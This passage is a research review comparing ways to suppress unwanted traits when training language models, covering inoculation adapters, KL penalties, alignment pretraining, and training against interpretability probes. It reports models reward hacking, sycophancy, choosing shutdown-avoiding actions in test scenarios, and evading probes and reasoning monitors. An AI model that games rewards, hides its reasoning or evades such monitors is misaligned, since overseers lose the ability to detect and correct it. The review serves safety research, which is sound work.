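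The results on false agreement depend on how the researchers found the steering direction, not on those questions. Steering beat prompting when the direction came from prompts like those in the training task, but did worse when the direction came from unrelated prompts.

Grant, Gillioz and colleagues compared inoculation prompting with steering on a trait they call evilness and concluded that the two methods protect a model through distinct mechanisms. Inoculation prompts lowered the model's loss on text that showed the trait, as the odds account requires, but steering could protect the model without lowering it. The account therefore explains prompting better than steering, although Grant and colleagues could not give a precise mechanism for prompting either.

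### Inoculation adapters

An instruction can supply only what the model is able and willing to do when asked. Riché and colleagues get around this by supplying the trait with an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the model:

1. Train an adapter on data that show only the unwanted trait.
2. Freeze it, attach it to the model, and train a second adapter on the real data, which show both traits.
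3. Discard the first adapter and keep the second.

In one test, they trained a model to write French in a cipher that shifts the first letter of each word by 7 places, the second by 8, and so on, so that "chat" becomes "jpjd". They wanted the model to learn French but not the cipher. Inoculation prompting didn't stop it from learning the cipher, because the model couldn't use the cipher on request. With an inoculation adapter, the model learned to speak French without reliably learning the cipher, even though the data for this training contained no plain French words.

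Adapters were also among the best methods in two other tests where instructions failed, one with a model that refused to write hate speech and one with a model that had not been trained to follow instructions. Preventative steering worked in two of the three tests.

The first adapter's training data need not resemble the real task, since adapters trained on unrelated conversations worked about as well as those trained on matching ones. But the choice of trait matters. A frozen adapter with random weights had no more effect than ordinary training, and one trained on the wrong trait suppressed the unwanted trait much less.

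Across nine tests, the basic adapter suppressed unwanted traits strongly but kept less of the wanted traits than inoculation prompting or preventative steering did. Two variants that learn when to weaken the adapter during training kept more of the wanted traits but suppressed the unwanted ones less. The confidence intervals are wide, so it is unclear how much any of the adapters improves on the best existing methods.

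The clearest advantage was in avoiding triggers. In three tests where inoculation prompting left strong triggers, the basic adapter added none, while the variants added some weaker ones. Riché and colleagues argue that removing the adapter makes a trait tied to it unreachable, whereas anyone can type a prompt that resembles an old instruction. They also had an automated auditor look for harmful prompts in 20 conversations with each model. The auditor found no prompt that made the models trained with the basic adapter significantly more misaligned than the original. They consider this weak evidence that no triggers remain.

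## Experiments that compare the two approaches directly

Most experiments so far compare one kind of intervention with ordinary training. Fewer apply both kinds to the same task, and in those neither is consistently better. In the bracket task, Wang and Murfet could suppress a rule completely but promote it only partly. When Bhalla and colleagues tried four methods on poisoned data, a penalty did about as well as supplying the unwanted trait. In other comparisons, encouragement works better, sometimes by a wide margin.

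### A few good examples

Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Generalization*, looked for ways to learn a skill from data that also teaches something harmful. They studied two cases.

In the medical case, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice, which normally makes a model give harmful answers on other subjects too. They wanted a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, as a convenient stand-in for any behavior that is acceptable in one setting and dangerous in others.

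In the mathematics case, they fine-tuned Gemma-2b-it, a small language model, to find greatest common divisors. In some examples the user proposed an answer and asked for confirmation, and the proposed answer was always right. The model's arithmetic improved, but it also began to confirm wrong answers, even to problems it solved correctly when asked directly. This sycophancy extended to questions about capital cities and medicine.

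In both cases the researchers also had a small set of good examples, less than a quarter the size of the training data. For the medical case these were about 300 helpful, honest and harmless answers. For the mathematics case they were corrections of false claims about capital cities. The researchers compared seven methods:

| Method | How it works |
|---|---|
| Mixing | Adds the good examples to the training data, with normal or extra weight |
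| KL penalty | Keeps output probabilities on the good examples close to the original model's |
| Representation constraint | Keeps activations on the good examples close to the original model's |
| Gradient projection | Removes the part of each task update that would affect the good examples |
| DPO | Trains on pairs of good and bad answers alongside the task |
| Safe LoRA | Projects the weight changes onto directions linked to earlier safety training |
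| O-LoRA | Learns the task and the good examples in separate sets of add-on weights |

In the medical case, mixing in the good examples at normal weight made misalignment slightly worse. Giving them extra weight reduced it, but the model then learned the medical task less well. The KL penalty and DPO gave the best tradeoffs between limiting misalignment and learning the task, though neither eliminated the tradeoff.

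In the mathematics case, the KL penalty and the representation constraint both looked promising, and gradient projection did best. If g is the gradient from the task and a is the gradient from the good examples, gradient projection replaces g with

g − (g·a / a·a)·a.

The result is orthogonal to a, so a small step along it leaves the loss on the good examples unchanged. The pirate projection failed because the model could not fit the text without the slang. Here the model can learn arithmetic without becoming sycophantic, so an acceptable solution is still available under the projection. The evidence is weak because results varied so much between the six training seeds that the confidence intervals are wide, even for ordinary training.

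### Why the good examples failed

Adding good examples is a form of encouragement, so these results count against simply preferring encouragement to prohibition. The model could answer prompts like the examples well and still misbehave elsewhere. A network can do well on training meant to encourage a solution without adopting it, just as it can lower a penalty without giving up the solution being penalized.

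Azarbal and colleagues reproduced the problem in a toy task. A model learned to name a color when given a position and a word from one of seven categories, such as foods or animals. They then reversed the colors for words about positive emotions only, and accuracy on every other category fell to zero. Adding examples with one word from another category restored accuracy on that word but not on the rest of its category. With five words, the improvement usually spread to other categories, except when the added words were about negative emotions, which are close in meaning to the words with reversed colors. Accuracy then rose slowly within that category and rarely improved in the others. Similarly, in the mathematics case, only good examples about greatest common divisors prevented sycophancy on that topic.

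The KL penalty used the same 300 examples, so it is surprising that it did so much better. One commenter pointed out that the two methods should be closely related. If p is the original model's distribution over answers and q is the trained model's, one version of the penalty is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p·log p − Σ p·log q.

Training can change only the last term, which is the ordinary loss on answers sampled from the original model, so training on such samples would have the same expected gradient as the penalty. The penalty probably did better because it gets more information from each example: it uses the original model's probabilities for every possible token at each position, while a written example gives only one correct token.

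A KL penalty discourages all drift from the original model on the chosen examples, good or bad, and it helps only because the original model already behaved well. Since the penalty doesn't target a particular solution, this result doesn't show that prohibition works better.

### Better good examples, and the cost of a KL penalty

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, reached a more favorable conclusion about good examples. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four narrow datasets: insecure code and bad advice about law, medicine and security. They enlarged each dataset by 5% with about 270 ordinary helpful answers, roughly as many as in the medical case above.

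They chose the answers either at random or by a score. To calculate the score, they ran each answer through the original model and through several models that they had deliberately misaligned on other subjects:

score = (L_mis − L_orig) / (L_orig + ε).

L_mis is the misaligned models' average loss on the answer, L_orig is the original model's, and ε keeps a very small L_orig from inflating the score. A high score marks an answer that a misaligned model would be unlikely to give. Many of the highest-scoring answers were refusals, and training on them made the model less coherent, so the researchers removed them.

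Averaged over the four datasets, the results were:

| Training | Misaligned answers to general questions | Bad answers in the trained subject | Incoherent answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
| Preventative steering | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% | 14.0% |
| Random good examples | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% |
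| Selected good examples | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |

As in the earlier medical case, an ideal method would reduce misalignment without changing performance on the narrow task. Using selected good examples came closest. In a 32-billion-parameter model, it left more misalignment (4.5%) than the KL penalty (2.8%) or steering (0.6%), but preserved far more of the narrow-task performance.

The variety of the good examples might explain why they worked here and failed for Azarbal and colleagues, who also did better with a more diverse set. The number of examples can't explain it. The two groups also scored answers differently. On a scale from 0 to 100, Kaczér and colleagues counted a coherent answer as misaligned if it scored below 30, while Azarbal and colleagues used a threshold of 80, so mildly bad answers counted only in the Azarbal test. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?*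 traced much of the wider disagreement to the usual test questions, which are short. Longer questions substantially changed the measured misalignment, so small differences between defenses are hard to trust.

Adding randomly chosen answers tended to make the model less coherent, so Kaczér and colleagues also tried adding answers that the original model wrote to randomly chosen prompts instead. These reduced misalignment about as much and, in the larger model, cut incoherent answers from 7.4% to 1.8%.

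Their KL penalty hurt performance partly because they applied it to the task data, where it opposes the changes the task requires. When they swapped the meanings of arithmetic operators, models trained with the penalty got at most 1% of problems right, compared with 30% to 38% for ordinary training. But the penalty slightly improved answers to questions in Faroese, a language the model barely knew. In reinforcement learning on school mathematics, a weak penalty lowered accuracy from 91% to 88%, and one ten times as strong lowered it to 61%, below the 66% the model had achieved before training. Adding good examples didn't reduce accuracy there, but steering toward evil at the strength used in the main tests cut it to 38%.

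A KL penalty can harm performance much less if it applies to the model's predictions on the prompt instead of its response. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* penalizes only the prompt predictions, leaving the response free to change. On three tasks where ordinary training led to cheating as often as 100% of the time, this kept cheating below 3% and matched or improved accuracy.

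### Adding good documents or removing bad ones

Developers can make a similar choice much earlier, when they assemble the pretraining data. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens and varied only the text about AI. For one model, they used a word list to remove documents about AI and replaced them with other text. For another, they kept all the documents and added synthetic ones, about 1% of the data, in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision and behaves well. A third model received the same amount of text about AIs behaving badly.

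Removing documents isn't a penalty, but it is a mild way of working against an unwanted solution without specifying a replacement. The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned but tempting, such as avoiding a shutdown. They had written the synthetic documents around some of these scenarios and held the others out. The models chose the misaligned action this often:

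| Pretraining text | Scenarios in the documents | Held-out scenarios | Scenarios in the documents, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| AI documents removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad behavior added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Good behavior added | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| AI documents removed, good behavior added | 4% | 4% | 7% |

Post-training taught all the models to follow instructions and refuse unsafe requests. The last column also includes a prompt telling the model to be helpful, honest and harmless. Without that prompt, the model with good documents rose from 9% before post-training to 13% after, while the ordinary model fell from 45% to 35%. The advantage shrank from 36 to 22 percentage points but remained large.

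This is the strongest result in favor of encouragement, and the results on held-out scenarios show that the model had not simply memorized the right choices. But the comparison with filtering isn't quite fair. The word list flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents, including neutral news and technical articles, so the filtered model learned little about how an AI might behave. Many of the added documents, by contrast, show an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it, which teaches the model about both choices. A narrower filter might have done better or worse.

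The encouragement also worked better when it was specific. Stories with friendly AI companions, including a rewritten *Huckleberry Finn*, helped much less than documents about high-stakes decisions. Tice and colleagues suggest that too much of the fiction is plot and scenery, or that small models can't generalize from everyday kindness to decisions about power.

The timing of good documents mattered less. Adding 500 million tokens of them in the last 1 billion tokens of training gave a rate of 15% after post-training without the prompt, close to the 13% from adding 11 times as many throughout. Surprisingly, spreading bad documents through all of pretraining led to a better model after post-training than unchanged text did, perhaps because the model had learned to represent bad behavior clearly enough for post-training to suppress it. Adding bad documents only near the end made the final model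 worse.

The good documents lowered the average score on seven capability tests from 49% to 45%, or to 47% when they were added late. Filtering lowered it to 48%. Some of these differences could be chance, because the researchers trained only one of each model, at about $35,000 each.

Tice and colleagues then trained the finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. The rates of misaligned choices hardly changed. But when they fine-tuned the models on bad medical, financial or sports advice, all of them became broadly misaligned, and the good documents gave no consistent protection.

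### What happens when the penalty ends

*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, by Soligo, Turner and colleagues, examines why training a model on bad advice about one subject has such broad effects. Ordinary training tends to produce the general solution, in which the model becomes harmful on every subject. Adding a KL penalty can produce the narrow solution, in which the model is harmful only on the subject it was trained on. Azarbal and colleagues note that, on the same medical data, the penalty did this better than mixing in good examples.

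According to Kaczér and colleagues' summary, the general solution is more stable, and it is more efficient because it needs a smaller change to the weights. Once the penalty ends, a little further training on the bad advice is enough to make the narrow misalignment general again.

A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose one weight, g, makes the model more harmful on every subject, and another, n, affects only its medical advice. The harmfulness of its medical advice is 2g + n, and its harmfulness on other subjects is g. Both weights start at 0, and training on bad medical advice raises 2g + n to 1.

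Ordinary gradient descent moves the weights along (2, 1) and reaches 1 when g = 0.4 and n = 0.2, a change of length 0.45. A strong penalty on harmfulness elsewhere holds g at 0, so n has to rise to 1. This narrow solution fits the data equally well but needs a change more than twice as long.

After the penalty is removed, the weights would stay where they are with squared error, but with cross-entropy, training keeps pushing 2g + n upward, again along (2, 1). When 2g + n reaches 2, g is 0.4, the same as in the model trained to 1 without a penalty. g returns to this value without weight decay, which could explain why the return is fast.

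Changing the learning rate doesn't seem to make the narrow solution easier to find. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tried 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and one subject, and none improved broad alignment while keeping training loss as low.

These results leave open whether encouragement lasts longer than prohibition, because the follow-up training differed. The models pretrained on good documents kept their behavior through harmless training, while the KL-trained models lost theirs when they continued on harmful data. When Tice and colleagues used harmful data, their models became misaligned too. A fair test would require training both kinds of model on the same data after the intervention ends.

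### When a penalty beats a reward

The closest comparison between rewarding a wanted cue and penalizing an unwanted one comes from experiments on image classifiers. In *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) trained networks on pictures of digits or clothing in which a square in one corner indicated the correct label, then tested them on pictures without that clue.

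Two of their methods relied on Grad-CAM, a technique that estimates which parts of an image most affect a network's output. One penalized attention to the square, and the other rewarded attention to the object. They also tried the input-gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues and a method that adds altered training images:

| Training | Accuracy on digits | Accuracy on clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.9% | 58.3% |
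| Reward for attention to the object | 96.6% | 58.2% |
| Penalty for attention to the square | 97.4% | 78.6% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 98.8% | 89.4% |
| Altered images | 98.9% | 87.7% |
| Ordinary, on images without squares | 98.8% | 89.1% |

On clothing images, the reward recovered none of the lost accuracy, while the matching penalty recovered about two thirds of it. Friedrich and colleagues point out that rewarding the right reason doesn't ensure that the network avoids the wrong one. A network can be rewarded for using the shirt and still base its decision on the square. People also find it easier to mark what is irrelevant than to know everything that is relevant.

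The input-gradient penalty did much better than the Grad-CAM penalty, so the choice of measurement also mattered a lot. On digits, the reward improved accuracy even though Grad-CAM showed more attention to the square afterwards (47%, up from 39%). *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL* (2023) reports that such methods mainly improve the explanation they train on, which again makes that explanation a poor measure of success. None of the methods improved accuracy on a set of skin lesion photographs.

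Hagos, Curran and Mac Namee (2022), in *Impact of Feedback Type on Explanatory Interactive Learning*, also preferred telling a network what to ignore. On two versions of the clothing data, networks told what to ignore reached accuracies of 85.5% and 86.2%, compared with 85.2% and 84.5% for networks told where to look. A network given neither kind of feedback did best, at 87.7% and 88.0%. But the test images still contained squares, so these accuracies are weak evidence of how well either method removes a harmful shortcut. The network's Grad-CAM maps are better evidence, and they overlapped more with the clothing when it learned what to ignore.

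Penalties can also work well against cheating in reinforcement learning if the developer can reliably detect it. *Countdown-Code* (2026) compared penalties for detected cheating with inoculation prompting, and both brought cheating below 20%. Inoculation prompting worked faster, but performance on the real task fell and only partly recovered, while with penalties it recovered and kept improving. Larger penalties also reduced cheating on two coding tests outside the training data, from 38% to 15% and from 14% to 3%. Removing cheating from the training examples used before reinforcement learning kept it near zero throughout. All these methods need some information about which answers are real successes or which ones cheat.

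### How closely the comparisons were matched

Tice and colleagues came closest to matching both data and compute. Their filtered and ordinary models trained on the same number of tokens, and their models with added documents trained on only 1% more. Friedrich and colleagues used the same images for their reward and penalty and repeated each run five times, but the two methods needed different annotations.

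Azarbal and colleagues gave most methods the same good examples and, for DPO, kept the total number of samples equal. They did not match compute, since a KL penalty also requires running the original model. Kaczér and colleagues used the same task data throughout, but adding good examples made the dataset 5% larger, and selecting those examples required running several models over the whole pool of candidates. Most of their results come from single runs.

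The mathematics experiments of Zhu and colleagues did not control for how much data each model learned from. The batches were the same size, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B already got most similar problems right, so the rewarded model probably learned from more answers than the penalized one, and the gap probably widened as accuracy rose. The penalized model still performed as well. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* found a further side effect in another model, whose responses grew steadily shorter when it trained only on right answers.

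The table lists the main comparisons. "No data" means that there is no result to compare.

| Study | Encouraged or prohibited | Benefit | Cost and side effects | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azarbal and colleagues | Encouraged good answers by mixing in examples | None at normal weight | Extra weight hurt the task | No data |
| Azarbal and colleagues | Discouraged all drift on good examples (KL) | Better tradeoff in both cases | Some loss on the task | No data |
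| Kaczér and colleagues | Encouraged good answers with selected examples | Broad misalignment fell from 19% to 1% | 5% more data; 13% of answers incoherent | No data |
| Kaczér and colleagues | Discouraged all drift on task data (KL) | Broad misalignment fell from 19% to 2% | Blocked some new skills; more coherent answers | No data |
| Tice and colleagues | Encouraged good behavior with added documents | Misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9% | 2 to 4 points on capability tests | Survived post-training and harmless fine-tuning, but not harmful fine-tuning |
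| Tice and colleagues | Removed documents about AI | Misaligned choices fell from 45% to 31% | 1 point on capability tests; lost neutral text too | Much smaller advantage after post-training |
| Soligo, Turner and colleagues | Discouraged all drift (KL) | Kept misalignment narrow | Needed a larger weight change | Lost soon after the penalty ended |
| Friedrich and colleagues | Rewarded attention to the object | Helped on digits but not clothing | Left the shortcut available | No data |
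| Friedrich and colleagues | Penalized attention to the square | Helped on both | Results depended on how they measured attention | No data |
| *Countdown-Code* | Penalized detected cheating | Cheating fell below 20% | Needed reliable detection; less cheating on other tests | No data |
| Zhu and colleagues | Rewarded right answers | Better with one try | Worse with 256 tries | No data |
| Zhu and colleagues | Penalized wrong answers | Better with one try, no worse with 256 | Lower output diversity avoided | Declined after several hundred updates |

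## Whether to train on interpretability tools or keep them for testing

Developers can use readings of a model's internals, such as a probe's score, to encourage desired solutions or to prohibit undesired ones. They also want to use those readings to check the finished model, but many researchers believe that training on a reading makes it unreliable for this.

### The case for keeping the tools out of training

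Steven Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) quotes two well-known statements of the objection to training on interpretability tools, then defends an exception. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that training against a detector of bad thoughts favors better thoughts, but also favors bad thoughts that are harder to detect. In 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz called the practice the Most Forbidden Technique. His rule is to train only on a model's output, never on how the model reached it, because developers examine the model's methods to notice when it misbehaves, and training on those methods would make them a less reliable sign.

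Suppose 20% of the models that a training process produces are deceptive, and a probe flags 95% of deceptive models and 5% of honest ones. If the developer uses the probe only as a test, 1.3% of the models that pass are deceptive. Suppose instead that the developer trains against the probe until it flags no models, and this makes half of the deceptive models honest. Every model then passes, and 10% of them are deceptive. Training has halved the share of models that are deceptive, but a model that passes is nearly eight times as likely to be deceptive as one that passes when the probe is used only as a test.

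A commenter on Nanda's post *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* explained that training on internals leaves a developer no deeper level to check. If a developer trains on behavior and the bad behavior disappears, the developer can still check the model's written reasoning, and then the activations behind that reasoning. After training on the activations, a clean reading could mean that the model is clean or that its activations now hide the problem.

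The objection to training on interpretability tools applies to rewards as much as to penalties. If a probe separates honest answers from deceptive ones, rewarding answers it classifies as honest is the same as penalizing those it classifies as deceptive. Encouragement avoids the problem only when developers don't train on a tool's output, for example when they add documents about well-behaved AIs to the training data. Prohibition can also avoid it, for example by penalizing answers verified to be wrong.

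### Proxies, and who has to prove what

Nanda answers that all training optimizes for proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what developers want. By current convention, it is acceptable to train on behavior but not on written reasoning, and he sees no fundamental reason to rule out training on internals. Internals might also help developers specify things that outputs can't, such as whether a model behaved well only because it could tell someone was watching.

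Proxies for behavior do fail when models are trained against them. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) cites models that learned to cheat too subtly for a language-model judge to notice, or to impersonate the judge. So Nanda's argument shows that internals aren't unusual as a training target, but it doesn't remove the worry that if training makes internals unreliable too, there is nothing deeper to check. He replies that "internals" covers many tools. If linear probes stop working, nonlinear ones might still work, and a probe for one concept might survive training against a probe for another. When he wrote the post, he also had no lie detector he trusted, so he didn't assume there was a working test for training to spoil.

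The value of keeping a test out of training also depends on how often training goes wrong. If 99% of the models in the example were deceptive, 84% of those that passed the test would be deceptive. A test can only select good models if training produces enough of them, so a developer whose methods nearly always fail may gain more from a better training signal.

The same commenter worried that laboratories tend to assume a useful technique doesn't teach models to hide things until someone shows that it does. A method that seems to solve reward hacking would therefore probably go into use without a reliable held-out detector. Nanda replied that outside researchers could easily show that models were hiding things, but he would also want evidence that the method had failed at its purpose or that the tool it broke was important.

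Researchers could measure how training on interpretability tools affects later detection by planting the same hidden behavior in many models. They would train some models to avoid activating a probe for the behavior, some to activate a probe for a specified alternative, and the rest on outputs alone. They could then compare how often held-out tools detect the behavior across the three groups, counting only models that still have it.

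Nanda also expects it to matter which behavior is trained. He is less worried about using internals to encourage a model to adapt to a user's culture or to prohibit it from filling code with unnecessary error handling. Neither has much to do with deception, so he guesses that training on them would do less damage to the tools auditors need. To test this, researchers could train on a probe for coding style and check whether a deception probe still works.

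### Frozen and retrained probes

Nanda worries more about probes that the developer retrains regularly, say every 100 steps, than about frozen ones. To evade a frozen probe, the model only has to move the concept out of one direction, and a new probe could probably find it afterward. If the developer keeps finding the new direction and training against it, the model may end up with a representation that no such probe can read, as Fel and colleagues' small network did. Nanda concedes that retraining would probably also make the method more effective.

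Another commenter challenged this by listing three possible outcomes of training against a probe:

- x: The model improves as intended, without changing how it represents the concept.
- y: The representation changes, but a new probe can still read it.
- z: The representation changes so much that a new probe can't read it.

Anyone who trains against a probe accepts some risk that the model will make a concept undetectable to probes. The commenter argued that if the model only moves the concept away from the current probe, and the developer refreshes the probe, the next round of training carries much the same risk as the last. A model that has moved a concept once may well move it again, but in the commenter's view this doesn't make the concept more likely to become undetectable. Nanda answered that repeated refreshing puts much more pressure on "the property of being probeable" and will eventually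 break it.

Both could be right. Suppose each round of training has a 10% chance of removing the bad behavior, an 89% chance of leaving it where a new probe can read it, and a 1% chance of hiding it from new probes too. As the commenter says, the odds in each round never get worse. But if the developer keeps refreshing the probe and training until a new probe finds nothing, the chance of removing the behavior rises to 91% and the chance of hiding it rises to 9%. The developer can't tell these two outcomes apart from the readings. With these numbers, training for one round against a frozen probe is less likely to hide the behavior, but usually leaves it in place, where a new probe can still read it.

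### A direct comparison

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested both kinds of probe. To reduce harmful answers, the researchers trained Mistral 7B, which had never learned to refuse, and a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed. To increase honesty, they trained Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model.

In each step, the model answers some prompts and a probe gives every token of the answers a score z, which is positive if the token looks harmful or dishonest. Training lowers the average of

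max(0, 1 + z),

which is zero only when every score is −1 or less. A KL penalty on ordinary requests limits other changes. As with the penalty that Wehner and Fritz used, the gradient passes through the probe into the model.

Training against frozen probes moved the models' activations to the safe side of the boundary, but the models kept the unwanted behavior. When the researchers instead trained the probes a little further after every model update, harmful answers fell substantially and honesty improved in models that kept at least 95% of their original performance on general tests. A single linear probe worked about as well as a set of 16 nonlinear ones. On Mistral, training with updated probes gave a better tradeoff between safety and general ability than DPO with the same amount of data.

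After training against the probes, the models rarely refused and often reinterpreted harmful requests as harmless ones, which is not what a developer would have chosen. The original Llama model refused to give a tutorial on making a bomb, but the trained version without refusals explained that a "bomb" is a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. This training was purely a prohibition, and rewarding refusals as well would have made it partly encouragement.

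After training with updated probes, newly trained probes could still detect harmfulness and dishonesty about as well as in the original models. Discarding the probes and fitting new ones from scratch after every model update made some later layers harder to monitor. So Nanda's worry was correct for the most aggressive form of retraining but not for the milder one. A probe that starts from its old weights probably lags slightly behind the model, whereas one fitted from scratch finds the best available direction each time and leaves the model fewer readable directions to use.

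These results don't settle whether probes would still catch a deceptive model. The researchers updated their probes on a fixed set of labeled answers, not on new misbehavior. A model can still represent the difference between honest and dishonest text in a form that probes can read while hiding its own intentions. The harmful models complied openly, so they had no hidden plan for the probes to detect.

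The design of the probe may matter as well as how often it changes. Wehner and Fritz found that frozen probes lost a little accuracy, which new probes recovered. They also cite reinforcement learning experiments by Gupta and Jenner, in which models learned to evade standard linear probes but not probes that use attention or take the highest score over all tokens.

### One set of tools for training and another for testing

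Tom McGrath, a co-founder of Goodfire, sees a real tension between training on interpretability tools and keeping them for testing. In Goodfire's essay, he suggests training a model with one set of tools and testing it with another. Training tools must use little compute because they run at every step. One example is the sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many labeled directions. A test before release can be much slower, so it could use activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, or automated agents that investigate a model at length.

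How well this split works depends on how often both tools fail on the same models. In the earlier example, 10% of models were still deceptive after training against the first probe. Suppose a second tool also flags 95% of deceptive models and 5% of honest ones. If it does equally well on the models that fool the first probe, 0.6% of those that pass are deceptive, less than half of the 1.3% from using the first probe only as a test. But if it misses half of the models that fool the first probe, 5.5% of those that pass are deceptive. The split does better than using the first probe only as a test as long as the second tool misses no more than about 11% of the deceptive models that fool the first.

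Keeping both tools for testing would be safer still. If their errors were independent, only 0.07% of the models that passed both would be deceptive. But the developer would have to reject 28% of all models, compared with 14% under the split.

McGrath concedes that independence has limits. The most successful interpretability tools so far share an assumption about how models represent concepts, so they could all fail if a model represented something differently. For this reason, he is more optimistic about highly expressive tools.

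*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool. One language model turns an activation into a written description, and a second turns the description back into an activation. Reinforcement learning trains the pair to make the reconstructed activation match the original. The description can contain anything that fits in text, so researchers don't have to choose a list of concepts in advance. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases where the model had recognized that it was being tested without saying so. The researchers checked their findings with independent methods.

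Simpler tools can also expose what training has hidden. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined individual neurons, which requires no trained probe. They studied open models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the training methods appeared to have hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

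If a developer has rewarded a wanted mechanism, the tool kept for testing should also look for the unwanted one, because a network can earn the reward and still rely on a shortcut, as with Friedrich and colleagues' clothing images. For either approach, researchers should measure how often the testing tool misses faulty models that the training tool has already missed. They could estimate this by planting a known fault in some models.

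### Readings that change the reward but not the beliefs

Byrnes agrees that training today's language models on interpretability tools in a straightforward way is almost certainly a very bad idea. He makes an exception for a different design, modeled on the human brain. People can feel bad merely because they believe a faraway friend is suffering. The brain's reward must therefore depend on something inside its learned model of the world, which makes compassion a kind of training on internal readings.

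He argues that this can work because the brain stores beliefs and desires in different places and updates them differently. Failed predictions change beliefs, while rewards change desires. A reading of someone's beliefs can affect the reward, which can then affect their desires. But the reward doesn't directly change the beliefs, so no gradient pushes them into a form that the reading would miss.

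Language models have no such separation. Let r(y, w) be the reading on answer y from a model with weights w, and let π(y) be the probability of that answer. The average reading is Σ π(y)·r(y, w), and its gradient has two parts:

Σ r(y, w)·∇π(y) + Σ π(y)·∇r(y, w).

The first part changes which answers the model gives. The second helps the model evade a probe by changing how it represents a given answer. Training that passes the gradient through the probe, as in the direct comparison above, uses the second part. Policy-gradient training uses only the first, which brings it closer to Byrnes's design. But the same weights produce both the answers and the activations, so an update that changes the answers can change the probe's readings as a side effect.

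A frozen copy of the model, like the one Prasad and colleagues used to score corrections, removes the second part completely, but it can't detect an intention that leaves no trace in the text.

Byrnes weakened his claim in a February 2026 footnote. Suppose the system already has two deceptive plans, one that triggers the alarm and one that doesn't. The reward won't directly create the second plan, but it will reinforce that plan if the system happens to try it. Training could also reach the second plan gradually if plans partway toward it earn some reward.

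Rewarding a reading that only the honest plan produces would do somewhat better than the penalty in this example, as in the earlier calculation with three options. But if the quiet plan also produced an honest reading, the reward would reinforce both plans equally.

A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested using gradient routing so that rewards based on internals update only the weights behind a model's desires, but added that such weights may not exist or may be hard to create without hurting performance. A small experiment could compare a network that has separate parts for prediction and choice with one that shares weights between them. Both would be trained with the same kind of probe-based reward, to see which network's probe stays accurate longer.

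### Rewarding a model for being readable

A developer could also make readability the trait to encourage. In one proposal from the comments on both posts, training recalculates the probe from the model's current activations and lets the gradient flow through that calculation. Moving the concept to another linear direction would then not hide it, because the probe would follow it. The commenter acknowledged that the model might still switch to a nonlinear representation.

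Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, apply a related idea to written reasoning. They reward reasoning for being informative about the model's own output, as measured by mutual information. This is the average, over pairs of a reasoning text c and an output y, of

log [ p(y | c) / p(y) ].

For example, if a model cheats on 10% of tasks overall but 90% of the time given a particular reasoning text, that text raises the predicted probability of cheating ninefold. The objective requires no monitor or labels for bad behavior, so the model has no detector to evade.

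Training that encouraged desired internal solutions improved monitoring in all three tested models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, including one that had learned to hide things from a monitor. In models without this damage, the training helped both reasoning monitors and probes predict unsafe responses better.

However, the objective rewards mutual information, which would be the same for reasoning written in a consistent private code as for a version in plain English. The results suggest that no such code developed with the amount of training used, but a longer run would be a better test.

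### What laboratories do now

Anthropic uses interpretability tools to monitor its models and investigate misbehavior. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that tools for translating activations into text are forming the basis of the company's production monitors. They aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

He also explained why they are becoming more urgent. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The less developers can learn from written reasoning, the more they lose if training makes their readings of the activations unreliable. Nanda considered Anthropic's uses of interpretability in auditing experimental when he wrote his post, so making the tools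 unreliable would probably do more harm now than it would have then.

Goodfire uses probes for both training and testing. It rewards corrections with them, and *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes it built to detect reward hacking in real time. McGrath's essay treats all the proposed solutions to the testing problem as hypothetical and says they would need extensive testing before anyone used them near a frontier training run. Google cited the run in which a penalty reached a model's written reasoning as an example of why it doesn't penalize that reasoning.

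Nanda expected frontier labs to avoid training on internals in the near future because it would complicate highly optimized software. A commenter disagreed, estimating that the changes would take a few days at most. Another comment in the thread pointed out that reward models, long used in training, are basically linear probes on a network's last layer. But a reward model usually scores text using its own activations, so it is more like Goodfire's frozen copy than like a probe on the model being trained.
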